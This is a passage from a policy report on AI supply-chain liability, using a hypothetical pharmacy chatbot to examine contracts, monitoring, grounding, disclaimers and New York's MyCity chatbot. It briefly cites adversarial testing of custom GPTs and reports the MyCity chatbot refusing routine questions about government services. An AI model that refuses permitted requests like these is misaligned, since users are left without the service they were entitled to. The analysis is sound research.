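Copyright arguably deserves different treatment, because the risk of copying comes largely from training data the builder can't inspect, while the harm from a false statement depends heavily on where the builder uses the model. But the tendency to approve 2,000 mg doses also comes from training the builder can't inspect, so the builder can only test for it.

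### Passing the terms along

A flow-down clause requires a customer to impose the same duties on its own customers or users. Anthropic requires every customer to notify its users that they shouldn't rely on factual statements in the output without checking them independently. Builders pass this warning on in their own contracts. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause, found in three software contracts, that binds the buyer to the latest version of Anthropic's terms and repeats the warning almost word for word. Slite, a maker of workplace software, also passes on a list of forbidden uses that includes "providing treatment instructions", according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

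The warning can easily fail to reach the user. If a software company builds the chatbot and sells it to the pharmacy chain, the chain's purchasing department accepts the clause and files the contract. The software company has then notified its customer, but the daughter learns nothing unless the chain also puts the warning on its website. The provider usually has no contract with her through which it could warn her directly. xAI's enterprise agreement expressly rules out any direct contractual relationship between xAI and its customers' users.

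Following the clause properly is also awkward for a pharmacy, which would have to offer a chatbot that answers questions about medicines while telling people not to rely on any fact in the answers. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen argues that people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". That is reasonable to expect of someone using ChatGPT, but less reasonable when the chatbot carries a pharmacy's name.

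### What a provider can detect

OpenAI used to vet applications in advance. In October 2022, according to the changelog in its usage policies, it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications. Since then it has relied on automated and manual monitoring. Businesses still need approval to give third parties direct access to its models. Under the old system, a reviewer could have asked the chain how its pharmacists would be involved, which monitoring software can't do.

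A provider can see the text that passes through its API. For paying customers, Google logs prompts and responses for a limited time to detect policy violations, and these logs include the builder's instructions to the model. A request for fifty testimonials from imaginary pharmacists would appear in the logs. The answer approving four tablets would too, but a monitoring system would have to detect that the dose was wrong. A provider that could do this reliably could check the answer before sending it.

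Much of what the rules require happens outside the API, so the provider can't see whether a pharmacist approved an answer, whether a warning appeared on the screen, or what else the father had taken. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use of the service.

Providers can usually respond to a violation in several ways. Google sends notices and may then impose restrictions for repeated violations, which users can appeal, according to a help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Google Cloud customers have 24 hours to fix a breach before Google can suspend them, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI can ask a builder to cut off a single user, or suspend the builder's own access, and commits to reasonable efforts to warn the builder first. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the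 customer or one of its users has broken the rules, and accepts no liability for the resulting losses. Suspension would stop the pharmacy's chatbot from giving more wrong doses, but it wouldn't alert the people who had already received one.

### How well enforcement works

The best evidence on compliance comes from custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and share through OpenAI's store. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues tested 782 of them for *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025). An automated system sent each GPT prompts designed to provoke a violation of OpenAI's policies. A language model then judged the replies and flagged signs of non-compliance in 58.7% of the GPTs.

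That figure comes from prompts meant to cause trouble, so it doesn't show that most custom GPTs misbehave in ordinary use. The GPTs dealt with romance, cybersecurity and academic work, so the results don't show how a pharmacy's health chatbot would do either. But OpenAI hosts these GPTs itself, and its service terms let it remove any of them without notice. If it misses this many problems in GPTs it hosts, it probably does no better with products that run on other companies' websites.

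Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the problems came largely from OpenAI's underlying models rather than the builders' customisation. Yet OpenAI's contract makes the builder "solely responsible" for any output based on the builder's content and settings. A builder can follow every instruction and still have a product that breaks the policy, because the underlying model breaks it.

Providers' own enforcement reports are about deliberate abuse. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for violating its policies, including scammers and covert influence operations. This work is useful against disinformation, but the count doesn't show how many networks OpenAI missed, or how often it acts against an honest business that never tested its chatbot. Google gives no numbers on its help page about enforcement.

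### Open-weight models

A provider can't monitor or suspend builders who run an open-weight model on their own computers, but it can still attach rules to the download. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers the open-weight MedGemma and other health models, forbids content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead". Meta's policy for Llama 4 goes further in one respect by requiring developers to tell users about any known dangers of their systems.

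To enforce such a rule, the provider has to hear about the violation from somebody else, such as a customer or a journalist, then find out who is running the model and threaten to sue. The threat may not mean much to the seller of herbal painkillers, who can work anonymously from a laptop and needs nothing further from Google or Meta. Compulsory licence terms, like those California has adopted for provenance marking, are also hard to enforce when nobody can see the breach.

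The gap is smaller when a builder rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, because the host can see the prompts and set its own usage policy. But a builder that dislikes the host's rules can download the model and stop using the host. A pharmacy chain would be easier to pursue than the anonymous seller, since it has a name, premises and a pharmacy licence it could lose. The pharmacy regulator probably deters such a business more than the model's licence does.

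### Between the provider and the customer

A software company that builds on someone else's model has to agree on terms with both the model provider and its own customers. Suppose it sells a chatbot to a pharmacy chain, which asks for a promise that the answers will be accurate and for $1 million of cover if a patient is injured. If the provider's contract caps liability at a year's fees, and the software company pays $10,000 a year, it can expect to recover at most $10,000 of a $1 million claim and would have to pay the other $990,000 itself.

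Many builders will refuse. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, warns in its terms that outputs are "not tested, verified, endorsed or guaranteed to be accurate" and leaves customers to check them. It also declines to cover claims that an output infringes intellectual property, although the big model providers offer their own customers some protection against such claims. The pharmacy chain could get worse terms from its software supplier than it would have got from the model provider.

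Marketing creates a similar conflict. After OpenAI's October 2025 update, the law firm Baker Donelson recommended in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that companies not position or market their AI tools as providing regulated professional guidance. But a pharmacy wants a chatbot because its customers have questions for a pharmacist, so a builder that follows this advice closely has less to sell.

The builder's contracts with its model provider and its customer may also run on different timetables. Anthropic can change its terms, or end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. OpenAI announced its latest policy changes on 21 October, and they took effect on 20 November. A builder that has promised a hospital three years of service could therefore have a month to redesign its product, move to another provider with different rules, or break one of its contracts.

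## Safeguards that application builders can add, and whether they do

The contracts make the pharmacy chain responsible for its chatbot's answers, and the chain can do a good deal to improve them without the provider's help. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) ranks the ways a business can adapt someone else's model, from writing instructions and supplying documents up to fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples). Most safeguards against false output are at the cheap end of that range. The pharmacy needs to know whether any of them would have stopped the chatbot from approving four tablets at once.

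### Narrowing the subject

The surest way for the chain to prevent wrong dose advice is to keep the chatbot from discussing doses. It can put this in the model's instructions, or add a filter that detects dose questions and refers the customer to a pharmacist. Both are easy to build, but doses are one of the main things people ask a pharmacy about, so the chatbot becomes much less useful. Some dose questions will also get through. A filter that catches "how many tablets can he take?" might miss "is it OK to double up if his back is really bad?"

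It may be better to answer dose questions without a language model. The rules on a packet are short enough that Kousar and colleagues fit those for three common painkillers into a small table of dose sizes, hours between doses and 24-hour limits. The chain could turn such a table into a web form where the customer enters which product he has, how much he plans to take and when he last took any. The form would always reject a single dose of 2,000 mg. It could also include a question about other medicines containing paracetamol, which might have prompted the daughter to check with her father. A pharmacist would have to keep the table current for each product, because the limits differ. For example, the US label for Extra Strength Tylenol allows 3,000 mg a day, less than the 4,000 mg people usually quote for paracetamol.

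Models also seem to invent less when the task is narrow and the prompt supplies all the facts. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested models on letters asking insurers to approve a treatment, with every relevant clinical detail in the prompt, and found no confirmed clinical fabrications in 135 letters. The paper warns that the risk may be higher in less structured use. A chat in which a worried daughter types whatever comes to mind is much less structured than these letters.

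The chain should probably not let customers upload photographs of prescriptions either. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, and no model came close to zero invented medication entries. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 invented the fewest.

### Grounding and refusing

The chain grounds the chatbot by adding a search step that picks passages from its product pages and leaflets. The main burden is keeping the documents complete and current. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a maintenance chatbot that endangers workers because its manuals predate a change to the machine.

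Grounding can also make answers worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts grade answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to 200 medical questions, with and without supplied documents. The search step fetched 16 passages for each question, but only 22% were relevant, and together they contained only a third of the statements that a correct answer needed. The models also selected poorly from these passages. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant ones, and most of the passages it cited were irrelevant. Factuality fell by up to 6% compared with the same model answering without documents.

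Both models are old, and the researchers searched PubMed, Wikipedia and medical textbooks, whereas a pharmacy would search a much smaller set of leaflets, so a pharmacy's results should be better. The remedies are still worth copying. Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the question before searching, which together improved Llama's performance on one set of medical exam questions by 12% and GPT-4o's by 3.4%.

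A perfect search step wouldn't solve the whole problem, since the models in the study by Kousar and colleagues could overlook missing information even when given the drug facts. In a separate condition, the researchers added a reminder to check the drug's strength, earlier doses, elapsed time, the 24-hour total and anything missing. This made the models more cautious and reduced wrong approvals, though it sometimes lowered accuracy. The reminder is one sentence long, so it is probably the easiest safeguard for anyone in the chain to add.

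The chain could test whether grounding helps its own chatbot by borrowing the design of *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, which asks each model the same questions with and without access to a clinical guideline.

The chain can also include an instruction to refuse when the passages don't contain an answer. This works only if the model detects that the answer is missing. In the study by Kousar and colleagues, 42 of the 230 questions lacked a necessary fact or needed clinical judgement, and the eight models identified between 7.1% and 78.6% of them. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, but it also approved only 51.4% of the doses that the labels permit, so a chatbot that cautious would turn away nearly half of the customers with a safe question. That is reasonable for a pharmacy, because an unnecessary referral takes a few minutes of a pharmacist's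 time, while a wrong approval can put someone in hospital. Even so, Terra approved about one in seven prohibited doses.

### Checking the answer before it goes out

Another safeguard checks the draft answer against its sources. A program, often a second language model, splits the draft into claims, looks for each one in the retrieved passages and blocks any it can't find. This adds a delay and at least one more model call to every answer.

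Checks for invented drug names can also raise false alarms. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* describes a check that flagged "citalopram" in a psychiatric letter as an invented drug. The letter correctly said "escitalopram", which contains the other name. Missing a real error is more dangerous. In *RxScribe Bench*, models more often attached an invented ingredient to a real medicine than made up a whole medicine, so a check that only confirmed the medicine's name would miss the more common error.

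Claim checking might well have passed the answer about four tablets, because the product page confirms the daily maximum and the checker would not have had access to the leaflet with the single-dose limit.

A pharmacist would almost certainly have caught the error. Suppose the chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a year, one in ten is about a dose, and a pharmacist needs two minutes to review each conversation. Reviewing only the ones about doses would take about 670 hours a year, or roughly a third of a full-time job. Reviewing every conversation would take nearly four full-time pharmacists. Customers who write at midnight would also have to wait until morning unless the chain paid for a night shift.

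*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a study by Ong and colleagues in which a language model and a physician found more medication errors together than either did alone. But they were checking prescriptions, whereas a pharmacist reviewing a chat sees only what the customer typed. The daughter couldn't have mentioned the cold remedy because she didn't know about it.

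### Logging and correction

Logging may help later customers, though not the first one who gets a wrong answer. A useful log records the question, the passages the search step fetched, the chain's instructions, the model version and the answer. The chain can then work out whether the search missed the leaflet or the model failed to use it. It can also look for other customers who got the same advice and warn those who left contact details. However, logging creates a growing collection of people's health questions, which the chain has to protect.

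*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues that AI supply chains have few standards for record-keeping, which makes it hard to tell where a failure happened or which company can fix it. Each company can then plausibly blame another.

The chain should log each step because safeguards affect one another. A filter that shortens the customer's question before the search could drop the words "at once", and every later check would work from the wrong question. Neumann and Singh complain that most audits test either the model alone or the finished product as a black box. If a pharmacy tests only the finished chatbot, it will learn that the chatbot approves bad doses, but not which part to repair.

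### What the chain needs from the provider

| Problem | What the chain can do alone | What it needs from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The model confuses single-dose and daily limits | Block the answer or use a form instead | Retraining, which would fix the problem for every customer |
| The model sounds certain when it is guessing | Ask it to rate its confidence, or ask the same question several times | The probabilities behind the answer |
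| A new version behaves differently | Rerun its own test questions | Advance notice, and time to stay on the old version |
| The chain doesn't know which errors to look for | Study its own logs | Data on errors seen by other customers, sorted by subject and language |

Some safeguards that builders can set up themselves are unreliable or may be unavailable. One is to ask a model the same question five times and trust an answer that keeps coming back. Kousar and colleagues found that Terra's five answers agreed 93.6% of the time, but its most common answer was right only 54.8% of the time, so when the model was wrong, it usually repeated the same mistake. Another is to measure how much probability a model assigns to its chosen answer. Kousar and colleagues did this only for the five open-weight models in their test, and a builder that rents a model can do it only if the provider's API returns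 those probabilities.

The chain could fine-tune an open-weight model on correct dose answers. Few pharmacies have the expertise to do this, and fine-tuning can introduce new errors. Hacker and Holweg imagine a model that generates a false criminal accusation against a law professor because its fine-tuning data included several news reports of similar accusations at the same institution.

One proposal is for the model provider to test the base model on standard benchmarks and for the application builder to test the adapted version in the setting where people will use it. If the provider also kept a copy of the base model, either company could rerun the prompt that led to a harmful answer to see where the answer came from. Under this proposal, it would be reasonable to attribute the fault to the builder's changes if the base model behaved well under standard test conditions.

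Keeping a copy is a good idea, but a clean test of the base model under standard conditions may not clear the provider. The test may not include any questions about paracetamol, and it could miss a weakness that does harm only in combination with a missing leaflet.

Companies in the supply chain have difficulty getting help partly because of how the chain is structured. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see along its own supply chain. A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. The paper concludes that in many cases nobody knows enough about both a model's production and its use to assess the risk reliably. This is a problem for any law that relies on somebody doing a risk assessment.

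Application builders also depend on model providers more than providers depend on them. A provider with thousands of customers can do without a pharmacy chain's business, but the chain may have built its whole website around the model, so it has to accept the provider's standard terms and update schedule.

*Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add standing instructions to a model but can see only those it wrote, so an application builder may not know all the instructions its chatbot follows. If a software supplier had told the model to "be reassuring and avoid unnecessary referrals", a pharmacy using it might never find out why its chatbot played down concerns about tablets.

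Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers ask new customers what they intend to build, much as banks question people who open an account, and that companies track data as it moves between them. This might help a provider warn pharmacies about doses. But it would mean reviving something like the application reviews that OpenAI dropped in 2022, and Cobbe and colleagues expect the horizon to be hard to overcome.

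Even a determined public customer can't always get information from its supplier. Ben Gansky of Arizona State University read three years of emails between a team of public planners in Oregon and their AI vendor. The planners insisted that the vendor and its technology be transparent, but ran into trade secrecy and non-disclosure agreements. A pharmacy that signed up online has less leverage than the planners did.

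### Engineers who expect someone else to check

Safeguards also get added only if someone thinks adding them is their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, including employees of eight companies, university researchers and open-source contributors. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they usually thought someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

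People far from the user said their work was too general to have particular harms. One compared it to making a machine that makes pipe, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain, assembling a translation system from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for them and expected the next engineer to know about bias. "The final responsibility lies at the client's side," he said. A technical lead at a virtual reality company, who worked close to the customer, was glad programme managers stood between him and the users. Others said nobody had given them time for such work, or worried that raising it would drive customers away.

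Widder and Nafus attribute these remarks to modularity rather than reading them as excuses. Modularity is the practice of dividing software into parts so that each team can ignore what happens inside the others. It is a sensible way to write software, but it gives everyone a professional reason not to examine the other parts. In the pharmacy's case, the provider's engineers would expect the chain to test doses, the chain would expect its software supplier to have done so, and the supplier would point to the provider's published health scores.

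The interviews predate ChatGPT and concern harms in general, so they can't show what share of today's chatbot builders check for false output. Widder and Nafus also found engineers who took responsibility. A team working on body scanners tested the product on themselves and talked frankly about how it felt. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported that a customer was using its software unethically. Reputation seems to have been a stronger motive than the checklists companies hand out, and it works best when the public knows whose product it is. A pharmacy's customers, for example, know the pharmacy's name, but few would know who made the model it uses.

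Reliable figures on how many builders add these safeguards are hard to find. But a New York City chatbot is unusually well documented, because journalists tested it and the city's auditors later obtained its internal reports.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules, as part of its MyCity online project. Microsoft supplied the AI through Azure, its cloud service. The software company Nuvalence worked on the tool with the Department of Small Business Services, and the city's Office of Technology and Innovation was in charge of it. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

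The Markup and another newsroom, THE CITY, tested the chatbot in March 2024. It answered that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for landlords. Days later, according to *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024), the chatbot answered that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten if it assessed the damage and informed customers.

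Microsoft said it was working with city staff to make the answers accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation". But the city had promised from the start that answers would come from its own web pages. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the search step was missing the right pages or the model was misreading them. The people most at risk were workers and tenants, who might never have seen the chatbot or its warnings.

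The original page warned that the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the investigation, the city labelled the chatbot a beta product and told users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice and to check them against the links provided. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, and it said yes.

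Mayor Eric Adams kept the city's chatbot online after journalists found errors in its answers, arguing that letting users find problems was a normal part of developing technology. Companies do improve products such as photo apps this way, but city staff could have found these errors before the launch by asking ordinary questions about wages, tips and rent, as the journalists did. Weeks before Adams defended the chatbot, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had told a panel that it had "garnered trust" and that legal trouble like Air Canada's over its own chatbot "can't happen to government."

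The city improved some answers and seems to have limited the subjects the chatbot would discuss. Other cities had done this from the beginning. According to Offenhartz, Los Angeles closely curated its chatbots' content and didn't use large language models for them.

New York's later restrictions led its chatbot to refuse questions it should have answered. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it refused questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, saying it had no information and knew only about city government topics. When the auditors asked about business waste twice in the same words, the chatbot refused the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. Of 48 questions the chatbot should have answered, it failed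 to answer 23 about government services, including who the mayor was.

The technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was over 95% accurate and had almost no hallucinations. The auditors replied that the office had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people had asked. Based on the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The office had also left out answers it classed as having "Room for Improvement".

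The two sides disagreed about user feedback in much the same way. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 of them clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, with 50 of those clicks negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfied, while the office preferred about 2.25%, which is roughly 50 out of 2,200 questions. Neither figure is an error rate, since annoyed users are probably more likely to click and, as with OpenAI's user-flagged conversations, nobody reports a mistake they didn't notice.

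The auditors recommended structured testing to find flaws, and the office said it already did this. Its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which lacked the detail to show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers. The office had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and cited its cost of about half a million dollars as an example of waste while explaining a $12 billion budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the journalists' coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. So outside reporting and a search for budget cuts led the city to close the chatbot, which its own weekly accuracy reports had not done. By 4 February, more than two years after its launch, the chatbot was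 gone, and a notice said its "beta test has ended". City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that his administration was starting to embrace AI by July.

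## Accuracy warnings shown to users

New York's MyCity chatbot displayed a warning from the start, and a stronger one after journalists tested it. The city's weekly reports counted correct answers, so no one could tell from them whether the warnings kept business owners from acting on wrong ones. Warnings like these matter because providers' contracts make builders responsible for false answers, and a builder that doesn't want to block a subject or pay someone to review answers can add a line of text under the chat window for almost nothing.

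A warning could have protected the father only if his daughter had noticed it, understood that it applied to the answer in front of her, and doubted that answer enough to read the leaflet or ask a pharmacist. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) takes a similar sequence of noticing, understanding and acting from older research on warnings. People drop out at every step, and if half of all customers did so at each of four steps (noticing, understanding, doubting and checking), only one in sixteen would check the answer.

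A good warning makes people doubt false answers more than true ones. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers 1,000 customers, 50 of the answers are wrong, and a warning makes one customer in ten ignore the answer whether it is right or wrong. Five people would then ignore a wrong answer, and 95 would ignore a right one. The warning might still do more good than harm if those 95 ask a pharmacist instead, but not if they guess.

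Warnings on chatbots take three main forms. A standing notice shows the same words on every screen, such as "AI can make mistakes". A triggered notice appears only when a customer asks a risky question, such as what dose to take. The third form is wording within an answer that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but" at the start.

### Standing notices

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, found that a notice shown with every answer helped people spot false ones. They showed 419 Americans 18 questions each, with answers written by GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a minor falsehood and six a major one. For example, when the right answer was "white", the minor falsehood was "a pale violet hue" and the major one was a brilliant neon green. About half the participants saw the notice, which was modelled on ChatGPT's at the time and warned that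 responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

The notice raised the share of minor falsehoods that people recognised from 25% to 32%, and the share of major ones from 48% to 57%. Their ratings of true answers hardly changed, so the notice helped them tell false answers from true ones rather than just making them more suspicious of every answer.

The effect was small, though. The notice explained only about 1% of the variation in how accurate people thought the minor falsehoods were, and about 2% for the major ones. People who saw it still missed two thirds of the minor falsehoods. Advice to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day, when the packet allows 1,000 mg four times a day, looks much more like a minor falsehood than a major one. The notice also made no clear difference to how often people clicked "like" or "share", so it may not have stopped the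 daughter from passing the advice on to her father.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured whether people followed advice, not what they thought of it. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate how many beans were in each of two photographed jars. Participants answered on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often deliberately wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information" and adapt it to their own problem.

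Without the reminder, people whose first answer to a logic question differed from the advice switched to the advice 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. With the reminder, the figures were 71% and 44%. Bo and colleagues divide the first rate by the second to get an "appropriate reliance ratio", which is 1 when people follow good and bad advice equally often. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62.

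That is a bigger improvement than Nahar and colleagues found, but it is less certain. A difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in 25, and the researchers tested three interventions on several measures, which made a chance result more likely. The reminder didn't significantly improve the ratio on the bean jars. Participants were also told not to consult outside sources, so they could "verify" an answer only by rethinking it.

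Other experiments are more discouraging. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with people "even when you are wrong" lowered trust in the chatbot slightly, by between 0.11 and 0.18 of a standard deviation. But these warnings had no clear effect on whether people thought they were in the right or meant to repair the relationship.

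The paper's title slightly overstates its findings. The results are consistent with the banners reducing people's belief that they were right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided in advance that any effect above 0.15 would matter. The researchers also tested flattery rather than false facts, and left open whether notices about mistakes have the same weakness. The two problems can overlap, as when a daughter hopes to hear that four tablets are fine.

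Making people acknowledge a warning doesn't seem to solve this. In one experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to dismiss a pop-up before editing an AI-written paragraph meant to express their views, and another before choosing between that paragraph and their own. Some pop-ups warned of specific distortions, such as making the writer's political opinion seem more extreme. Without any pop-up, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI's version 57.8% of the time. No pop-up reliably changed either figure.

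The results probably differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate accuracy, which hints that they should look for mistakes, whereas the flattery and writing experiments measured what people went on to believe or do. It may also matter whether readers can judge the answer for themselves, since they can find a flaw in an argument by reading carefully but can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. A warning may prompt people to use what they already know, but it can't tell someone who doesn't know that paracetamol has a single-dose limit what that limit is.

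All of these experiments were also short. A regular chatbot user sees the same line of small print hundreds of times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. Making the line bigger may not help much. Todkar, a school student in California, compared small print, bold print and a banner against no disclaimer, and found no significant difference in how strongly people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. With only 52 participants, the survey could easily have missed a real effect. It is more useful as a caution about asking people such questions, because those who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw the bold version.

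### Uncertainty inside the answer

Unlike a standing notice, which is the same for every answer, an expression of uncertainty can identify the doubtful ones. Its wording greatly affects whether people rely on the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an AI's answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's".

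In a September 2023 experiment on how an AI tool's expressions of uncertainty affect its users' accuracy, 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. All of them could look things up online, and most also had an AI search tool that got four of the eight wrong. People whose tool never expressed uncertainty got 64% of the questions right, while people with no AI got 74%. When the tool began half its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but it seems", its users got 73% right. With impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but it seems", they got 68% right, and the difference from 64% could be due to chance.

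The first-person phrases also led people to check more answers. They searched the internet for 34% of answers that began with one and 23% of those that didn't. A pharmacy would want this, and hedging could probably work better than it did in this experiment, because the researchers had not matched the hedges to the wrong answers. But the tool was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people trust it less would have helped. The hedging also made people less willing to use the tool in future, which gives a builder a commercial reason to leave it out.

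To hedge in the right places, a model needs some signal that it might be wrong. Asking it the same question several times wouldn't provide that signal, because in the dosing study by Kousar and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra usually repeated its mistakes. A chatbot that hedged only when its answers varied would have approved many wrong doses without hedging.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of displaying a chatbot's confidence. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one screenshot of a question and answer about plant care, physics or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg twice a day, rising to as much as 7,400 mg a day for some patients. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence as a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or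 a phrase in the answer. Others showed only sources or nothing extra.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Right answers were also rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence display influenced people about as much as whether the answer was true. Low confidence lowered the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, whereas the notice in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues affected only the ratings of false ones. People were slightly more wary of the medical answers than of the others. One reason may be that both labetalol answers ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional.

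The researchers also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to check it herself. A pharmacy that displayed such a number could therefore discourage some customers from reading the leaflet.

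Citations can mislead people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, a supporting citation raised the share who took the model's advice from 34% to 77%. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, a citation cut the share who resisted its advice from 92% to 35%. New York told MyCity's users to check answers against the links provided, but if a citation can stop doctors from doubting an answer, it might well do the same to a shop owner.

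### Notices tied to risky questions

A pharmacy could show a notice only with answers about doses: "This chatbot sometimes confuses the limit for one dose with the limit for a whole day. Check the leaflet." People would see this notice less often than a permanent one, so they might take longer to start ignoring it. It would also describe the specific mistake. None of the experiments above tested a notice like this on false facts, so its advantages are plausible but unproven.

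Models used to add a somewhat similar warning themselves, a reminder that they weren't doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer was 26.3% for the 2022 model, and averaged 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

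The 2022 figure is shaky because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2025 figure averages four models: GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice. They didn't count recommendations to see a doctor, which many people would consider more useful.

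The researchers report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and over a quarter of those about mammograms and skin. Averaging the four 2025 models across the three types of image gives about 10%, which would still be a fall from 2023, but a much smaller one.

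Answers about medicines have never had many disclaimers. In 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may have been more worried about emotionally sensitive subjects than about clinical accuracy.

These tests used the providers' APIs, so they show roughly what a builder gets when it pays to use a model. A pharmacy chain that wants medical warnings has to write its own rather than rely on the model, because the models' warnings had nearly vanished by 2025 and the chain's provider had no contractual duty to keep them.

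Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting the disclaimer seems worth trying, but including one in every answer seems less promising because it would amount to a permanent notice on a pharmacy's website.

Tying notices to risky questions also requires software that recognises those questions. If the software misses some dose questions, it will miss them whether it is set up to show a warning or make a referral. Once the chain can detect a dose question, it could send the customer to a pharmacist or to a form with the limits built in. Either would protect people better than a warning, whose main attraction is that the chatbot can keep answering.

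### Whether people check

Most people already know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least some of the time. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 regular AI users the same month. Nearly 95% said they sometimes checked the output, but only 14 people said they always did.

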